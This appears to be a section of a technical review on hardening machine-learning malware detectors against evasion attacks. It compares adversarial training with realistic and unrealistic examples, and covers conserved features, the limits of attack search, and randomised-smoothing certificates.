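For each kind of training, the researchers attacked the detector, added the results to the training data labelled as malicious, retrained the detector and repeated the process. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files held out of training. The table shows the share of these files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

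| Detector | No hardening | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on edited features | Edited features, essential ones fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numbers | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Training on edited features worked for PDFRate but left the structural detectors much weaker than training on the real attack did. The last column shows the results when the substitute attack could not change conserved features, those an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. An automated procedure found eight of these for SL2013 and seven for Hidost. Some mark the script that does the harm, and others mark ordinary parts of a PDF that the script needs in order to run.

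The improvement probably comes from avoiding mislabeled training examples. An unrestricted attack can delete the harmful script from a file's feature list, leaving a description of a harmless file that is still labeled malicious in the training data. Holding the conserved features fixed prevents this. It also made SL2013 and Hidost more accurate on unaltered files than unrestricted training did, which fits this explanation.

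Conserved features are hard to find from statistics alone. Tong and colleagues built a model that kept only the eight features most useful for telling malicious files from harmless ones, and just three of them were conserved. A missing author name may be a good sign of malware, but an attacker can easily add a name. Conversely, an attack may need a feature that is no sign of malware, such as a list of pages. Expert judgement was also unreliable. Holding only the JavaScript features fixed, the obvious choice, gave 100% robustness for SL2013 but 53% for Hidost, which is worse than holding none fixed.

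A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but at a 4% false alarm rate it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files. The conserved features were more useful for limiting the attack used in training than as a detector on their own.

The detectors ranked differently against attacks not used in training. MalGAN, which only adds features, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time, but it never evaded those trained with conserved features fixed. The researchers also wrote an attack that exploited a bug in PDFRate's feature extraction to hide the conserved features. It defeated a detector that used only those features, but the detector trained on all the features, with the conserved ones fixed, caught 98% of the files.

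### When unrealistic examples are good enough

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) compares training on realistic and unrealistic examples for text, botnet traffic and Windows malware. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one, FENCE, kept related features consistent. For Windows malware, the unrealistic attack was again PGD and the realistic one was AIMED, which alters real program files and runs them to check that they still work.

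The table shows how often each model correctly classified examples from the realistic attack, and how many seconds each attack took to make one example.

| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples | Seconds per example, unrealistic and realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 0.15 and 0.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 0.15 and 0.7 |
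| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.12 and 0.95 |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% | 0.002 and 45.3 |

None of PGD's botnet examples obeyed the rules for valid traffic, but training on them protected the model completely against FENCE. Invalid examples can therefore be useful for training, even though they can't be used to measure how often a real attacker would succeed. They helped a little for text and hardly at all for malware, and generating up to four times as many did not close the gap in either field.

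Training on examples that obeyed the feature rules was not enough to harden the malware detector either. The researchers also trained it on examples from MOEVA, the genetic search described earlier. These examples satisfied every rule they had written, but the detector's accuracy against AIMED was 75.8%, slightly lower than with no hardening. MOEVA had changed only features that record how often each byte occurs, while AIMED also changed features for imported functions.

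Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples help when they move in the same direction as realistic ones, move a similar distance and change the same features. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. The similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnet data, but 0.39 for malware. In the botnet data, the realistic and unrealistic attacks both relied most on the number of bytes sent through one network port, so a model that learned to rely less on that feature was protected against both.

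Direction alone does not explain the text results. Cosine similarity was 0.92 for the tweets, higher than the 0.88 for the Neris botnet, but training on unrealistic examples brought only about a quarter of the improvement that training on realistic ones did. The researchers found that TextFooler's examples were spread over a wider region than the misspellings, which may explain the difference. Distance is also an imperfect guide, since FENCE moved the Neris examples about four times as far as PGD did. These explanations are plausible, but comparing only three fields is not yet enough to predict what will happen in a fourth.

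Realism is also a matter of degree. The better text training used TextFooler, whose changes did not meet the standard for preserving meaning that Morris and colleagues proposed, so it too relied on an approximation.

### Training on realistic attacks

Later studies trained malware detectors on changes that a real attacker could make. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened a component of a commercial antivirus product; the component reads reports of what programs do when they run. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) worked on three families of Windows malware. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) hardened seven Android detectors against an attacker who adds pieces of code from harmless apps.

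| Study | Attack success before | Attack success after | Performance on unaltered programs | Success of an attack not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | 80.2% | 1.6% | accuracy 99.0% → 99.1% | not reported |
| Jurečková and colleagues | 77–96% | 0–1.9% | accuracy the same or higher | not reported |
| McFadden and colleagues | nearly 100% | 9.9% | F1 80.4 → 74.8 in the first month | 16.3% |

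The antivirus results show how much the choice of training examples can matter. Gradient-based training, which did not account for what programs can do, lowered attack success only from 80.2% to 71.8% when the attacker could make up to 2,000 changes to a report.

Realistic training can be very slow if the defender has to build and run every altered program. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that this would have taken about seven years on their equipment, at 150 seconds a run. They instead edited the reports, making only changes that a working program could produce, and finished in 45 hours on average. Defenders can take this shortcut because they need to know only what a working attack would look like to the detector. But the shortcut depends on the editing rules being right, and the researchers checked these on only a handful of running programs.

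One round of attack and retraining may not be enough. For the DCRat malware family, Jurečková and colleagues found that a single round lowered attack success only from 96% to 90%, while repeated rounds brought it to zero. After one round, the detector recognised the first batch of evasive variants, but the attack produced others that it missed.

The variety of the training examples also matters. McFadden and colleagues compared two attacks that could add the same pieces of code. The 2020 attack by Pierazzi and colleagues always adds the piece that helps most, while the other attack learned by trying many different combinations. Detectors trained on the learned attack missed 9.9% of the malware modified by that attack and 16.3% of the malware modified by the older one. Detectors trained on the older attack missed 35.6% of its malware and 62.4% of the learned attack's.

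The 16.3% is an average, and one of the seven detectors let through 51.2%. The unfamiliar attack also added pieces of code that the detectors had seen in training. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the detectors on half of the pieces and gave the attacker the other half. The learned attack's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. Here S(x) is too small, and the hardening gave almost no protection against changes outside it.

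Hardening lowered the Android detectors' F1 score at first but slightly raised the three-year average, from 26.7 to 29.5, perhaps because the altered apps resembled some later malware. Monthly updates with newly labelled apps raised that average to 47.9 but partly undid the hardening, with attack success rising from 0.1% to 19.4%. When each update also included new attacks, F1 was 49.0 and attack success was 0.6%. These tests used an attacker whose strategy was fixed in advance, so they were easier for the detector than the test that gave 9.9%.

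### When the search finds nothing

Adversarial training often stops when the attack can no longer find an evasive variant. The detector is robust only if no such variants remain, but the search may simply have been too weak to find them.

Tong and colleagues' results show that a search that finds no evasive variants can be misleading. They trained SL2013 against EvadeML for ten rounds, after which EvadeML found no evasive variant of any of the 40 files used for training. MalGAN then evaded most of the detectors hardened in this way, although it only added features and EvadeML could also add objects. EvadeML may therefore have been able to make at least some of the evasive changes but failed to find them.

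McFadden and colleagues saw the same problem during training. When the attack searched a fixed amount in each round, it found far fewer new evasive examples after five rounds. When they doubled the amount of searching every five rounds, the attack kept finding new examples through all 15. A defender who had stopped after the fifth round could have concluded that the detector was robust when the attack was only short of computing power.

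Jurečková and colleagues conclude that their repeated training "exhausts" the attacker's search space. For the Strab malware family, successive rounds found 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 new evasive variants. The count had already fallen to 25 and risen again to 99, so the final 1 is weak evidence that few variants remain. The researchers also tested with the same attack they used in training and, judging by their percentages, on only about 50 malicious files per family. An attack that could succeed on 5% of files would still fail on all 50 about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

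Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a detector resists a given set of changes with probability p exactly when the best possible attack strategy succeeds with probability 1 − p. Their training method is not guaranteed to find that strategy, so the measured success rate is only a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve.

When a search for attacks finds none, the defender also has no adversarial examples to train on. Rullo considers new malware campaigns, for which a defender may have only a few samples and no well-trained detector to attack. *Phantomware* therefore starts from a pretrained detector's internal representations of harmless programs and moves them in directions that distinguish malware. This always produces training examples, but they are not representations of real programs. Rullo reports better detection of unseen variants, so the examples appear useful, but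 this doesn't prove that they cover what attackers can do.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that the detector gives the same answer for every input within a stated region around a given input. It covers every attack in that region, including those that no search has found. It doesn't prove that the answer is right, since a detector can also have a certificate for a malicious file that it labels benign.

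Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates. The detector makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If nearly all the copies get the same answer, a small change to the input cannot overturn the vote. When the alteration is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ on every feature, and a share p of the copies get the majority answer, the answer is safe from any change whose L2 size is below

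R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since the detector can test only a sample of copies, it uses a cautious lower estimate of p.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to 2,381 features of Windows programs. In its worked example, σ is 0.3 and 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious. With 99.9% confidence, p is therefore at least 0.78, which gives a radius of 0.23.

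However, their method doesn't meet the formula's assumption, because it sets about 20% of the features to zero and adds noise to only a tenth of the rest. Suppose a detector flags any program whose first feature is above 0.1, and a malicious program has a value of 0.11. The method erases that feature in 20% of copies, adds noise to it in 8% and leaves it alone in 72%. The detector flags about 76% of the copies, so with enough copies the formula gives a radius of about 0.21. But lowering the feature by 0.02, to 0.09, cuts the flagged share to about 4% and reverses the decision. If the method had instead added noise to every feature, the flagged share would have been about 51% and the radius 0.01, which is exactly the distance to the threshold.

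The experiments don't make up for this gap. Giri and colleagues used a program to rewrite the code of real malware without changing what it does. The unprotected detector caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A large difference appeared only when the researchers also disturbed the features directly. With 40% of the feature groups disturbed, the unprotected detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. So smoothing helps against random disturbance, but the real rewriting was too weak to test either detector.

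### Distance between features or edits to the file

A certificate can also cover changes to the file itself. Giri and colleagues list two malware defences from 2023 with certificates for raw bytes. One covers patches and appended data, and the other covers changes to a continuous run of bytes.

Edit distance, a more general measure, is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into another. To certify against such edits, a detector can delete bytes at random instead of adding noise. It makes many copies of the file, deletes each byte in each copy with probability d, and joins the remaining bytes. It then classifies each shortened copy and takes a vote over the results.

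Suppose an attacker makes r edits. With probability dʳ, the random deletions remove every byte in which the two files differ, and both files leave the same copy. The share of copies that the detector flags can therefore fall by at most

1 − dʳ

If d is 0.99 and the detector flags 95% of the copies, the share flagged stays above half for up to 59 edits, whatever they are. Covering more edits requires a higher d, which leaves the detector less of the file to judge. To cover 1,000 edits, d would have to be about 0.9994, leaving about 600 bytes of a one-megabyte file.

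The two kinds of certificate cover different real changes. The table compares a valid feature-space certificate with a radius of 0.3 on unscaled features with the certificate for 59 edits.

| Change to a program | Within 0.3 in feature space? | Within 59 edits? |
|---|---|---|
| Alter one byte of a number in the file's header | often not, as the number may change by millions | yes |
| Add one text string of 20 bytes | no, the count of strings rises by 1 | yes, if nothing else has to change |
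| Swap two long blocks of code | possibly, if totals and frequencies barely change | no |
| Append 1,000 harmless bytes | no, the file size rises by 1,000 | no |
| Compress or encrypt the whole program | almost certainly not | no |

Both certificates cover only changes up to a limited size, so they don't cover some of the easiest attacks, such as appending thousands of bytes. A monotone detector's guarantee covers additions of any size, as long as they don't lower the value of any feature.

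Both regions also contain changes that no attacker could use. A feature-space certificate covers programs that import a fraction of a function, and an edit-distance certificate covers files that no longer run. If a detector fails certification, the only changes that defeat it may be ones that no attacker could use.
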